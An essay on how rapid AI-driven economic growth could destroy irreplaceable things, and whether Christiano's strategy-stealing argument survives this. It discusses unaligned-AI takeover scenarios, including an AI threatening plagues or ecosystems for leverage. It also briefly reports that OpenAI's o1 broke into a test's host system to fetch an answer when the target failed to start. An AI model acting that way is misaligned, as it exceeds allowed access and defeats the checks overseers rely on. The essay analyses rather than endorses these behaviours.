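# Irreplaceable losses during rapid AI-driven growth: what later wealth cannot buy back

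## The plan to accumulate resources now and choose values later

Advanced AI could make the world economy grow much faster than it ever has, and that growth could destroy things that no amount of later wealth can bring back. Species could go extinct, ecosystems could collapse, languages could lose their last speakers, and archives could rot or burn. Many people may die before the new wealth reaches them. People worried about losses like these long before they worried about AI. But AI makes them important in a new way, because one of the more hopeful accounts of a future with powerful AI depends on people being able to gather general resources now and later turn them into whatever they decide they want.

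In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, the American researcher Paul Christiano defined an *aligned* AI as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". An unaligned AI is trying to do something else. The usual example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which stands for any goal that is easy to state and worthless to people.

Christiano's definition is harder to apply where people do not know what they want. Most people have no settled view on the largest questions, such as how many people the future should hold, whether minds that run on computers count for as much as minds in bodies, and how much of nature should stay wild. They can still sensibly tell an AI to make them richer, keep them safe, make sure they stay in control of the proceeds, and ask them again later. Money, energy, land and computers are useful for almost any purpose,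 so it seems that people can collect them first and choose the purpose later.

### Why humans might keep their share

Christiano set out the case in a 2019 essay. Suppose that humans, with aligned AIs working for them, control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1%. The unaligned AI has the advantage of knowing exactly what it wants. But even if its goal is to make paperclips, at least for a long while it would mostly do what an ambitious agent with any other goal would do, such as earn money, build factories and defend what it owned. Humans can have their own AIs do the same and keep the proceeds. If each 1% that humans control grows as much as the unaligned AI's 1%, humans should end up with about 99% of all resources.

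Christiano called the premise behind this plan the *strategy-stealing assumption*: for any plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size has a matching plan that wins them about as much *flexible influence*, meaning power over the future whose use they can decide later. The name comes from a game theory argument that in some symmetrical games the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could have used it too. Christiano imagines human-owned AIs looking for good plans as skillfully as a rival AI does, rather than copying the rival's moves, which would always leave them a step behind.

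The figure of 99% comes from a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In these games, the players' payoffs always add up to one, and if two players swap moves, they also swap payoffs. Suppose one player faces a coalition of ninety-nine. If each coalition member independently uses the lone player's strategy for choosing moves, all hundred players are in the same position, so each can expect 1% of the total and the coalition can expect 99%. The guarantee is slightly weaker when the coalition cannot be divided evenly into groups the size of the opposing side. Seven players facing three can form two groups of three that copy their opponents' strategy, with one player left over, so they can count on two thirds of the total rather than seven tenths. A minority has no comparable guarantee.

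The theorem requires players who can copy one another. Taylor points out that in the real world a good move depends on the player's position, so it is not obvious what copying someone else's policy would mean. The theorem also requires a fixed total, and for irreplaceable things this is the more important requirement. The result covers how players divide that total, but not games in which their moves shrink it or change what it contains. If the best way to gain resources involves clearing a forest, then humans who hold 99% of the resources and copy that method will keep their share, but they will do something like 99% of the clearing and the forest will be gone.

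Christiano treats the range of possible futures as roughly fixed because he thinks it depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet affect. Expanding into space faster would bring a few more of them within reach, but astronomical changes take billions of years, and present decisions shift the timing of expansion by decades. So he thinks that what people do now affects the long run mainly by changing whose preferences carry weight, or by causing extinction. This seems right if one measures the future by its total matter and energy. A rainforest or a language is too small to count on that measure, and much of the dispute is about whether it is the right one.

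Humans must also match the rival's influence in a "flexible" form. A paperclip maximiser could accept an investment that pays out only in paperclips, but humans who have not yet chosen their values need resources they can later convert into whatever they decide they want. Christiano finds such matching most plausible for money and ordinary resources. It is less plausible for, say, manoeuvres in a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one set of values.

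### Letting AIs compete while people think

In a later essay on how people might spend the period of accumulation, Christiano separates competition (earning money, racing to build, running campaigns, fighting wars) from deliberation (finding out what we want, learning, settling disagreements). He fears that competition will change the people who take part in it, so that they come to hold whatever views help them win. One remedy is for two rivals, Alice and Bob, to agree to stop competing until each has worked out what they want. But they would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an edge later, and Christiano doubts that people could arrange this soon. His alternative is to let the competition continue but keep deliberation separate from it. Alice's AI and Bob's AI make money, fight if they have to and protect their owners, while Alice and Bob think about what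 they want. Once they have a clearer idea, they tell their AIs how to use the winnings.

Christiano expects explosive economic growth, and technology close to its limits, within 50 to 100 years and perhaps much sooner. He hopes that moral change will meanwhile go slowly, with people living recognisable lives, arguing, and raising new generations. An AI-run economy could then do most of its building on Earth before its owners had decided what they value. A pause would spare a forest while Alice and Bob talked, but separating competition from deliberation would spare it only if somebody had told the AIs at the start to leave it alone.

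Christiano does discuss one thing that the race itself can destroy for good. Alice and Bob would both like to promise to treat each other with respect while neither knows who will win. Once they know the result, that opportunity is gone, and Christiano calls the workarounds he suggests rather weird. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long debated these questions with him, came closer to the present subject in a reply to the 2019 essay. Dai described how an unaligned AI might use up resources that humans would have valued in order to get resources that suit its own goal. Aligned AIs would copy it, and by the time humans knew their own goals, it would be too late. He then set the point aside because Christiano had spoken of an interim arrangement that might last a thousand years or so and would end before humans drew on most of the universe's resources. That is a fair answer for the stars,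 but it does little for things on Earth, which a growing economy reaches first.

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Joe Carlsmith described a common version of the plan, in which everyone has a highly competitive AI that makes money, fights wars and brings back resources for its owner to use. He called this vision strange and problematic in many ways, but thought it had a core worth examining. To make sense of it, he distinguished the labour, the values that direct the labour, and the things valued. If you hire a guard to protect your children while they sleep, the guard supplies the labour, your values direct it, and the children are what you value. In what he considers the typical case of strategy-stealing, a utilitarian competes with a paperclip maximiser and behaves exactly as it does until the last step, when the maximiser builds paperclips and the utilitarian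 builds something better.

The paperclips do not exist yet, so nothing can happen to them during the struggle, whereas the children can be lost. A guard who won every fight but lost the children would have failed. A plan to gather resources now and choose values later therefore suits people who care only about things that have yet to be made. Species, languages, manuscripts and living people are more like the children, because they already exist and can be lost.

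### The plan as an argument

The *accumulate-first plan*, then, is to let AI systems gather resources now and let humans decide later, after reflection, what to use them for. To show that humans lose little by following it, one needs at least the following premises:

1. What humans will want on reflection, they can make or buy with general resources.
2. Gathering those resources destroys nothing that humans will want and cannot remake.
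3. The people on whose behalf the AIs gather are still there to benefit when the choice comes.

None of these follows from the strategy-stealing assumption, which concerns only how much influence humans end up with. Even if humans get their full 99% of the influence, they may no longer be able to buy some of what they wanted.

Extinctions, lost cultures and lost records count against both premise 1, which concerns what wealth can do, and premise 2, which concerns what accumulating resources does. People may, on reflection, want the actual descendants of today's tigers, a particular small language that parents still speak to their children, or the contents of a burnt archive that nobody copied. If no laboratory or budget could supply these things once they are gone, premise 1 is false, whatever caused the loss. Premise 2 depends on the cause. If a language loses its last speakers to old age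 in a valley that no factory ever reached, accumulation did not cause the loss, and faster growth might have paid for teachers who could have saved the language. A loss counts against the plan only if accumulation caused it, or if people let it happen because they were waiting to choose their values.

Premise 2 is also in some tension with the reason for the plan. People are supposed to gather flexible resources because they do not yet know what they will want. But then they also do not know that they will never want a given beetle species or dialect, so it is hard to call its destruction harmless.

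Deaths count against premise 3. Someone who dies ten years into the accumulation has no say in a choice that the survivors make two centuries later, and gets nothing from it, however wisely they choose. How much this matters depends on whether one sees the beneficiary as humanity, which carries on, or as the people who were alive when the plan began. Christiano leans towards the former, at least where values are concerned. He argues that present values are the product of many generations that each gave way to the next, and he is inclined to do the same for the generations that follow.

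### Where Christiano expects the assumption to fail

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption could break down. The most important, he thinks, is the first: people may learn to build smart AIs without learning to build aligned ones, and then they have nothing to compete with. The others, in his order, are

- drift in values from one generation to the next;
- institutions that come to pursue aims of their own;
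- human fragility;
- the ease with which others might manipulate the humans whom an AI serves;
- values that spread because they are easier to persuade people of;
- bargaining in which a small party threatens to wreck everything;
- recklessness on the part of agents who do not mind if the world ends;
- easier coordination among agents with simple goals;
- complications that arise if many civilisations like ours exist in simulations;
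- preferences about things other than long-run influence.

He concludes that the assumption is not really true but is a good enough approximation to work with. Some readers found the list more persuasive than the conclusion.

Two of Christiano's eleven reasons the assumption might fail bear directly on irreplaceable losses. The fourth, human fragility, is that humans have to protect things an AI may not. Humans want to stay alive, and they may also need to stay alive to work out what they want and tell their AIs. An AI that cares only about paperclips can therefore gain leverage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. Christiano notes that the asymmetry may also run the other way, since machines rely on complicated infrastructure. He mentions storing people for later revival as an extreme fallback, which he expects nobody will need. Carlsmith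 also lists the protection of frail biological humans among the reasons the assumption "may well be false in important ways".

The eleventh failure is that people care about things besides their influence over the distant future, and whatever they spend on those things they do not invest in growth. A rival with no other interests, and no scruples about means, can put everything into growth. Christiano replies by counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. That part is hard to separate out for the losses discussed here, because a living forest or a living grandmother may matter to people both as part of the present and as part of what they would want the long-run future to contain or to have come from.

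### What would undercut the plan

Christiano offers an approximation, so a single counterexample does not refute him, and counterexamples to the premises are easy to find. For example, the extinction of one frog species that people will later miss makes premise 2 false as stated. The size of the losses matters more, as does how much influence humans would have to give up to prevent them.

Humans who start with 99% of resources, against a rival with the other 1%, can give up a large share and keep a large lead. If they permanently set aside half of their resources for nature reserves and archives, they would have 49.5 units left to grow against the rival's 1 and would still end with about 98% of the total. Growing more slowly than the rival is more dangerous because the loss compounds. Each time the rival doubles its holdings while human holdings stay the same, the ratio of human to rival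 holdings halves, and after seven missed doublings the rival holds more than humans do. A smaller majority, such as 60 to 40, disappears after one missed doubling.

If people can protect irreplaceable things while giving up little influence over the future, the plan needs only a list of exceptions: gather resources, but leave these places, records and people out of it. This is true even if the things on the list are worth a great deal. The plan would also need only a correction if protection required a large sacrifice but people, on reflection, didn't care much about what had been lost. To undercut the plan, accumulation would have to destroy things that people would later count as a large part of what they had hoped for, and sparing those things would have to mean giving up most of their influence over the future. People would then have to decide which of the two they cared about more before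 they had reflected, and the plan was attractive because it let them postpone that decision.

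## How much of the Earth rapid growth would take, and what sparing it would cost

AI takes up very little of the Earth so far. In 2025, data centres of every kind used roughly 1.5 to 2% of the world's electricity, an average of 50 or 60 gigawatts, and AI accounted for only part of that. If solar farms supplied all of it, at about 5 watts of steady power per square metre, they would cover roughly 12,000 square kilometres, about the size of Qatar. The data centres themselves would add a few hundred more. Farming covers about 48 million square kilometres, a third of the world's land, and most of that is grazing. That is about four thousand times as much land as computing would take, and even very fast building in 2026 barely changes the ratio.

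Computing also does damage that this figure leaves out. Making chips requires mining and water, and data centres still get much of their electricity from fossil fuels, whose carbon dioxide warms habitats thousands of kilometres away. A badly placed mine or data centre can destroy a rare wetland. But farming, logging and fishing now do far more harm to wild places, and changing what people eat would probably save more habitat in 2026 than closing every data centre.

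The heat that computers give off is tiny for now. Sixty gigawatts spread over the Earth's surface is about a ten-thousandth of a watt per square metre, while the greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 3 watts per square metre. Any serious threat to the Earth from AI-driven industry depends on growth that has yet to happen. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that more computation on Earth must mean more energy use and so more waste heat. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses does end up as heat, but the paper takes heat to be strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation, whereas engineers have for decades got more computation out of each joule.

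### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) at the research organisation Forethought tried to estimate how fast that growth could be. They call it a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

A car factory today cannot build another car factory, because people have to make, install and run the machines. If AI-controlled robots could do all of that work, factories could build the machines for more factories, and those could do the same. The whole system of mines, foundries and assembly lines would grow the way a population does, without any single robot having to copy itself.

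Davidson and Hadshar expect this to start only after AI has automated mental work, which happens on computers and leaves plenty of data to learn from. It should also go more slowly, because a company that has trained a capable AI can run millions of copies at once but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

At first, people would keep doing manual work while AI told them how to do it better, for example through phones with cameras and microphones. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise output about tenfold, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. This gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how fast people can work. Robots would then take over the manual work. Later, very small machines might do it, since small things generally copy themselves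 faster than large ones.

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. With today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it, Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling might take about a year. One of their methods starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half as much as its own buildings and machines, so it would need about two years to replace itself. Better management by AI might cut that time by a factor of two to four. The method is crude because it treats a dollar of breakfast cereal as equivalent to a dollar of machine tools and leaves out the power stations and roads that factories rely on. At one point in their appendix, they give the estimate as "a few years" instead of one.

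Growth would then speed up. Manufacturers learn by making things, and if robots become twice as easy to make, their number grows twice as fast. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. The figure for the economy as a whole is three. If it takes three doublings and the first takes a year, the first three take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. The total never exceeds six years, however many doublings there are. Nothing physical can keep doubling forever, so on these assumptions growth would hit some limit within six years.

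The speed at which organisms multiply is a rough guide to how fast an industry could grow. Some bacteria populations double in hours, but bacteria are probably too simple to build an industry. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days. Davidson and Hadshar put the fastest plausible doubling time at days or weeks.

They doubt that a shortage of raw materials would stop this. Shortages have never yet capped economic growth, because people used less of the scarce material, switched to another or got better at mining it. Common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen are also enough to make a capable worker, since human bodies are made of them. They therefore see energy as the limit, and think the world's energy use could rise a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, more than eight thousand times what people now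 use, so the upper end of that range is roughly all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Their estimate of how many robots the Earth could carry allots 5% of that sunlight to the robots, enough for a hundred trillion that each use as much power as a human body. Today's solar panels would have to cover about half the planet, oceans included, to deliver that much.

Davidson and Hadshar add that people may choose to stop well short of this. But on their account, a shortage of copper will not protect a forest, so people will have to decide to leave it standing.

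### How quickly waste heat becomes a problem

People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and almost all of it turns into heat. Spread over the Earth's surface of about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that is about 0.04 watts per square metre. A hundredfold rise would bring it to about 4 watts per square metre, which is about the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Climate scientists expect such a doubling to raise temperatures by about 3°C in the long run.

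A hundredfold rise is 6.6 doublings, which would take under seven years at one doubling a year, or under five if growth speeds up after every three doublings, as in the example above. A further tenfold rise would bring the figure to about 40 watts per square metre, a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

The figure of 4 watts applies to energy from fossil fuels, nuclear plants or satellites that beam power down. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of the sunlight would have turned into heat anyway. The calculation also assumes that energy use doubles whenever the economy does, but in rich countries it has grown more slowly than output. If energy use doubled only every second year, the hundredfold rise would take thirteen years. Robots also start from almost no energy use, so those years count only from when they use about as much energy as the whole of today's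 economy. Together, these factors might delay the outcome by a decade or two, but continued doubling would still lead to it.

The 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes the Earth's ability to shed waste heat as the physical limit on a machine-run economy that would be hardest to engineer around. If such an economy gave off more heat than the planet can radiate into space, the Earth would soon become uninhabitable for people and other animals. That would create pressure to move industry off the planet, and there is little reason to keep computer chips in particular on Earth.

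Heat also spreads, so a nature reserve closed to digging would still warm along with everywhere else. Protecting the Earth therefore requires a limit on energy use as well as rules about land. Human competitors all have some reason to agree on such a limit, but machines can work at temperatures that would kill people and forests, so an AI that needed neither could go well past it.

### How far 1% of the surface goes

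Collecting sunlight on the ground avoids most of the extra heat but takes up space. One percent of the Earth's surface receives nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ watts of sunlight before losses, roughly a hundred times present energy use. Only about half of that sunlight gets through the air and clouds to the ground, and today's panels turn about a fifth of what arrives into electricity, which leaves about ten times present use. Because most of the Earth's surface is ocean, one percent of the land would supply only about three times present use.

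A hundredfold rise in energy use would need about 54 million square kilometres of today's solar panels, slightly more than the area of all the world's farmland. Better panels and sunnier sites could cut that by more than half, and a joule of electricity usually does more work than a joule of coal. But an industry that started on 1% of the land and kept growing on Earth would cover all of it after 6.6 doublings, which would take under seven years at one doubling a year and under seven weeks at one a week.

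### The price of leaving land alone

Anyone who spares land while a rival uses all of theirs gives up some growth. To see how much, suppose that two parties own equal areas of equally good land, and that both have reached the point where output is proportional to the land they use. One party uses everything. The other leaves a fraction *s* of its land alone, so it produces 1 − *s* times as much. To catch up, it would have to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Measured in doublings, it is behind by

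log₂(1/(1 − *s*)).

| Share of land left alone | Output compared with using all of it | Doublings behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 10 |

Sparing half of the land delays growth by one doubling time, and each further doubling time of delay spares half of what remains. Sparing 99% of the land would therefore delay growth by between six and seven years if output doubles every year, or by about a month and a half if it doubles every week. This calculation probably overstates the delay, because it treats all land as equally productive, and cloudy forests and steep mountains are poor places for solar farms. If the spared half of the land would have yielded only a quarter of the power, the delay falls from 1 doubling time to 0.4.

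Sparing land causes a one-off loss, whereas the loss from slower growth compounds. The one-off loss can still be large enough to matter for the accumulate-first plan. In the earlier example, a coalition holds 99% of the land and a rival holds 1%. If the coalition spares 90% of its land, it still works about ten times as much land as the rival. If it spares 99%, it works 0.99% of the total against the rival's 1%, so it loses its whole advantage.

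This matters only under fairly special conditions. First, land has to be what limits growth. While machines cover only a thousandth of it, growth is limited by how fast factories can build more factories, so the owners can leave the rest alone and grow almost as fast. Second, the parties have to be racing for shares of something, such as territory in space, that will mostly go to whoever is larger when the race begins. If both then grow at the same rate, a party that starts out a hundred times larger on Earth will stay a hundred times larger in space. If nobody is racing, sparing land only means getting rich somewhat later.

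A party that moves into space early may never have to choose between sparing land and keeping its share of the total economy. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much power as the Earth intercepts, so an economy that already used all of the Earth's sunlight could double about thirty-one more times before it used all of the Sun's. Once much of a party's growth happens in space, sparing land on Earth hardly affects the size of its economy. A treaty would also solve the problem, because if every party spared the same fraction of its land, all would shrink by the same factor and their shares would not change. Sparing land puts a party at a large disadvantage when it is still confined to Earth, has nearly filled it, and cannot reach an agreement with the others.

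### Rivals who would not hold back

Christiano conceded that a rival willing to use any means could pull ahead. If the fastest way to grow involves draining wetlands, and 99% of owners refuse to do it, the other 1% will grow faster. But he argued that people who together hold most of the world's power can forbid the method and act against anyone who uses it.

That seems right only while they are still a majority. If a rival with 1% doubles every week while everyone else doesn't grow, they have less than seven weeks to act, and they would need inspectors and agreed penalties in place beforehand. Opponents can also put pressure on a majority that loves a forest by threatening the forest.

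Most parties in a race to settle the universe would rather not waste resources on speed, just as both sides in an ordinary arms race would rather spend less. Carlsmith is optimistic that they could avoid many such races, because an agreement would leave all of them better off. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would agree, since it could not make paperclips from matter it had burned. He worries more about rivals with whom no bargain is possible.

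Carlsmith's hard case is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agreement to waste less offers it nothing, because it wants to burn things. He leaves open how realistic such agents are, but suspects that competition favors them, since agents who come to value growth for its own sake may outgrow those who want it for something else.

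The standard remedy is to prevent such agents from arising or from becoming powerful, and Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of that. But it frightens him, because whoever could limit everyone's growth, weapons and expansion could also build a tyranny or halt all progress. One commenter on the talk was less worried, and put the chance that defenders will have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%. On that view, leaving locust-like agents alone would lose about a fifth of the future's value in expectation. This offers little reassurance about things on Earth, because defenders of a distant galaxy need only keep attackers out, while a neighbour can ruin a forest by heating the air without crossing its border.

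### A scenario that preserves 99% of the world

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, which tries to describe a world that grows very fast and spares most of the Earth. Its subtitle is *Plan A* because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. World output still grows roughly two hundredfold during the 2030s, according to a footnote, even though governments have negotiated severe limits on robot production.

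In the scenario, the world has three kinds of territory by 2036. Special industrial zones contain strip mines like artificial Grand Canyons alongside city-sized factories full of robots. Many people live in arcologies, tall complexes of homes and shops surrounded by nature. The remaining 99% of the world consists of historic and nature preserves. Yosemite, Paris and New York look much as they did in 2025, but with more tourists. Most of the robot economy is moving to space.

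The scenario needs much less energy per dollar of output, much better solar panels, or a great deal of industry off the planet within a few years. If output rose two hundredfold at a steady rate over the decade, it would be about 24 times as large by 2036, but today's panels on 1% of the land would supply only about three times present energy use. If energy use kept pace with output and fossil or nuclear power supplied the rest, waste heat would reach about 1 watt per square metre by 2036 and 8 by 2040. The scenario does avoid the problem of one government holding back while others race ahead, since the governments agree to limit robot production.

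An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, complains that nobody has explained who would do the preserving, or how. It puts protected natural areas at about 18%, with the world struggling to reach a target of 30% by 2030. If people simply drifted away to the arcologies, the buildings they left empty would collapse, and even Yosemite needs people to maintain its paths and look after its wildlife. If instead someone negotiates the preserves, it is unclear who decides which neighbourhood becomes a warehouse, or what happens to residents who refuse to leave. A market would mostly preserve the places where rich people live. AI could help with the work, but much of the knowledge of how to look after a place exists only in the heads of local people, and many communities would resist outsiders.

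One reader of the essay pointed out that most of the land people use goes to farming, which could move indoors and into tall buildings if electricity and labour became cheap. The same reader expected early AI industry to run short of minerals and energy but not land, and thought it would need at most 1% of the planet's surface and probably ten to ten thousand times less. That may well be right for the early years, but industry would need more land than that after a long run of doublings on Earth. Another reader suggested that planning rules already keep most inhabited places roughly as they are. The essay's author replied that the arcologies in the scenario are located where they are partly to escape such rules.

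Preserving the 99% would also do less for wildlife than it might seem, because the 99% includes Paris and San Francisco, and presumably farmland. Keeping a wheat field as it was in 2025 protects it from strip mining but doesn't restore the grassland it replaced. The figure is best read as a limit on new industry. The effect on particular species and habitats would depend on what happens inside the 99%.

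### Whether a superintelligence would spare the Earth

*AI 2040* describes a world whose governments want to keep the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligent AIs that do not care about the Earth would kill everyone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he answered people who say that such AIs would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big.

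As seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that fraction of the Sun's energy to leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he is rich; he would have to want to. An AI that did want to keep people alive would need little of the Sun's energy to do it, since all the human bodies on Earth run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the planet.

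Yudkowsky does not think trade would save people either. The law of comparative advantage shows that a country can gain by trading even with a neighbour that makes everything more cheaply, but this depends on both countries continuing to exist. The law did not protect horses from slaughter once there were cars. If an AI can get more out of the Earth's sunlight than people could ever pay for it, the AI gains more by taking the sunlight than by trading for it.

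He also doesn't expect AIs to stop at a few gigawatts, because companies train them to persist with hard problems and earn less from easygoing ones. He gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which took a security test whose target had failed to start. It found a way into the system running the test and got the answer from there.

Several people objected to the example of Arnault because he has given something like $100 million to charity, a far larger fraction of his wealth than $77. Others pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which seems easier to grant than a gift. One commenter answered that by then many generations of earlier AIs might have claims of their own, and they could ask why humans deserve a planet after doing so little for the Neanderthals and chimpanzees. Another suggested that an AI might spare its creators to show any other superintelligences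 it meets that it can be trusted. A sceptic replied that a superintelligence would see humans as something like rocks, with no ability to negotiate.

Christiano has made a more serious reply, arguing that AIs might care about people a little, and that a little could be enough when sparing the Earth would take so few of their resources. But an AI that would give up a tiny amount of resources for someone's survival might not give up enough to leave a whole planet in place while it took apart everything around it. It might also care about people in a way that they would hate, or preserve every person without preserving any forests. Even the commenter who pressed Christiano's argument on Yudkowsky granted that an AI with some concern for humans could look after them as computer uploads, using far fewer resources than it would need to save the physical Earth.

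Yudkowsky seems right that no one will want to spare the Earth just because doing so takes little sacrifice. But for those who do want to, the sacrifice really is small. With his fraction, the formula for how much restraint delays growth implies that sparing the Earth's sunlight would set back an economy spanning the solar system by about a fiftieth of a second, at one doubling a year. Even people with a modest share of influence could bear that delay, and some propose to keep the Earth as it is and transform the rest of the cosmos. But growing economies reach the Earth's forests before they reach the other planets, so the instruction to spare the forests has to come early, when obeying it may still set the economy back by several doublings.

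## What makes a good impossible to buy back

If people could restore forests once they were rich, nobody would need to slow economic growth to spare them. People who want to protect a forest or an old building usually claim that the loss would be irreversible, that the thing is irreplaceable, or that no amount of money could make up for losing it. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true when the other two are false.

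Burning a ten-dollar note is *irreversible*, since nobody can turn the ash back into the note. But any other ten-dollar note would do just as well, and so would ten dollars' worth of groceries.

A woman who pawns her grandmother's wedding ring gives up something *irreplaceable*, because no other ring, not even an exact copy, would fully make up for it. But she can undo the loss by paying the pawnbroker, and if he offered her enough money to buy a house, she might take it and think she was better off.

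A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C, which is not *substitutable*, since no amount of bread or gold will make up for going without it. But a few limes will cure him, and any limes will do.

Even if a thing is irreplaceable, payment might still compensate for losing it, as the philosopher Erich Matthes points out in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* (2013). The owner of an irreplaceable painting may have good reason to sell it, and she can do so without thinking that money is valuable in the way a painting is.

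The political theorist Robert Goodin, who wrote in 1983 about the ethics of destroying irreplaceable assets, later distinguished two kinds of compensation. One gives people new means to the same ends, as when an insurer replaces a stolen bicycle. The other helps them pursue different ends instead, as when a court awards money to a pianist who has lost a hand. A very rich civilisation could provide the second kind generously. Whether that would be enough depends on how easily one good can replace another, and on how this changes as wealth grows.

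A loss does the most damage to the accumulate-first plan if nobody can undo it, nothing else is good in the same way, and no amount of other goods can make up for it. If enough other goods can compensate, the future is different from what it might have been, but no worse.

### Three questions to ask about a lost thing

Before deciding whether later wealth could buy a particular thing back, it helps to ask:

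1. Can anyone physically make the thing again?
2. Does anyone still know what to make?
3. Would the remade thing have the value of the original?

Better technology helps a great deal with physically rebuilding something that has been lost. It helps us work out what the thing was like only if some record or trace survives. Someone with a machine that could put every atom in its place would still need to know where the atoms went. Technology also can't settle whether the copy is as good as the original, because that depends on what people have reason to value.

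| Lost thing | Can anyone make it again? | Does anyone know what to make? | Would the new one have the old one's value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted gold bar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warsaw's old town | Mostly | Mostly | In part |
| The shrine at Ise | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the tradition lasts |
| Burnt manuscript, with a photograph | Yes | Mostly | As a text, but not as a relic |
| Burnt manuscript, with no copy | The materials, but not the text | No | No one could tell |
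| Felled ancient forest | Not for centuries, with today's methods | In part | Philosophers disagree |

Buyers of gold care about weight and purity, and any refinery can supply both. But melting a gold bar that carries a Roman stamp destroys something a refinery cannot restore.

German forces destroyed more than 85% of Warsaw's historic centre during the Second World War, most of it in 1944. After the war, Poles rebuilt it using drawings that architects and students had made before the destruction and Bernardo Bellotto's eighteenth-century paintings of the city. They reproduced the streets and façades fairly closely, but put modern flats behind many of the façades. UNESCO added the rebuilt old town to its World Heritage List in 1980 as an outstanding example of reconstruction. The builders' work gave the new town a value that the original did not have. But most of the rooms where people slept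 in 1650 are gone, and the reconstruction could not bring them back.

About every twenty years, most recently in 2013, carpenters at Ise in Japan build a new shrine on the plot next to the old one, then take the old one down. The custom dates from the seventh century, although it lapsed for more than a hundred years during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. New timber doesn't make the shrine less valuable to worshippers, because they value the form of the building and the tradition of renewing it. Robots could presumably match the joinery, but if they took over the work and the last trained carpenters died, the tradition would end even if the new shrines were built correctly.

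When a manuscript is destroyed, a good photograph of it still preserves the words. But the photograph may miss erased writing, the make-up of the ink and whatever else a later scholar might have thought to test, and nobody can take a better one. If no copy exists, the loss is far worse, because the words are gone too and better printing cannot recover them.

An ancient forest is hard to replace on every count. Foresters can plant seedlings in a season, but replacing five-hundred-year-old trees takes five hundred years, and some beetles and fungi live only in old or rotting trunks. A future technology might shorten the wait, but its users would still need to know what had lived there, and biologists have not even named many of the insects and fungi in a large tropical forest. Even if the users had a perfect record and could recreate the forest exactly, it would remain unclear whether the copy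 was as good as the original.

### Faked forests and forged paintings

In *Faking Nature*, the philosopher Robert Elliot (1982) examined a promise that mining companies were then making in Australia. A company wants to clear a stretch of dunes to mine rutile, a titanium mineral. Everyone involved agrees that the dunes have value apart from their use to people. The company promises to put them back as they were, and argues that the loss of value is therefore only temporary. Elliot calls this argument the *restoration thesis*. Anyone who lets growth destroy a forest because a richer civilisation can rebuild it relies on the same argument.

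A real dispute of this sort arose over Fraser Island, off Queensland. Australia's deputy prime minister suggested that mining could resume once the public knew more about how companies reclaimed the land. The commissioners of an official inquiry held that even successful replanting would not bring back the impression of a wild island.

Elliot supposes that the company restores the dunes in every detail, which no real company could do. He then describes exact copies that people would not accept as equal to the originals. In one example, you have a sculpture in your garden that is too fragile to move, and the council wants to run a sewer through the spot. Its engineer offers you a replica that no expert could tell from the original. You might prefer this to nothing, but you would hardly think it made up for your loss. In another, someone gives you a Vermeer for your birthday, and you learn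 that it is a perfect replica of one that no longer exists. Elliot also describes a delicate carving that you treasure until you find out that somebody killed a person to get the bone for it. After that, you no longer value it as you did, although the carving has not changed.

Elliot thinks the important fact about a wild place's origin is that nobody made it. A great city and a rainforest can both be overwhelming, but people value the forest partly because it belongs to a world they do not control. Putting a national park boundary around the forest does not take away this value, because the forest inside still has an unbroken history. Felling the forest breaks that history, even if the trees later grow back by themselves.

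A replacement can fall short even if nobody notices the difference. Elliot imagines John, who loves wilderness. A captor might wire him to a machine that simulates a long hike, leave him in a plastic forest, or take him to a real forest replanted over an old strip mine. John doesn't notice and is happy each time. The replanted forest is far better than the plastic one, which is slightly better than the machine, but none of them gives him what he wanted, which was a forest not made by people.

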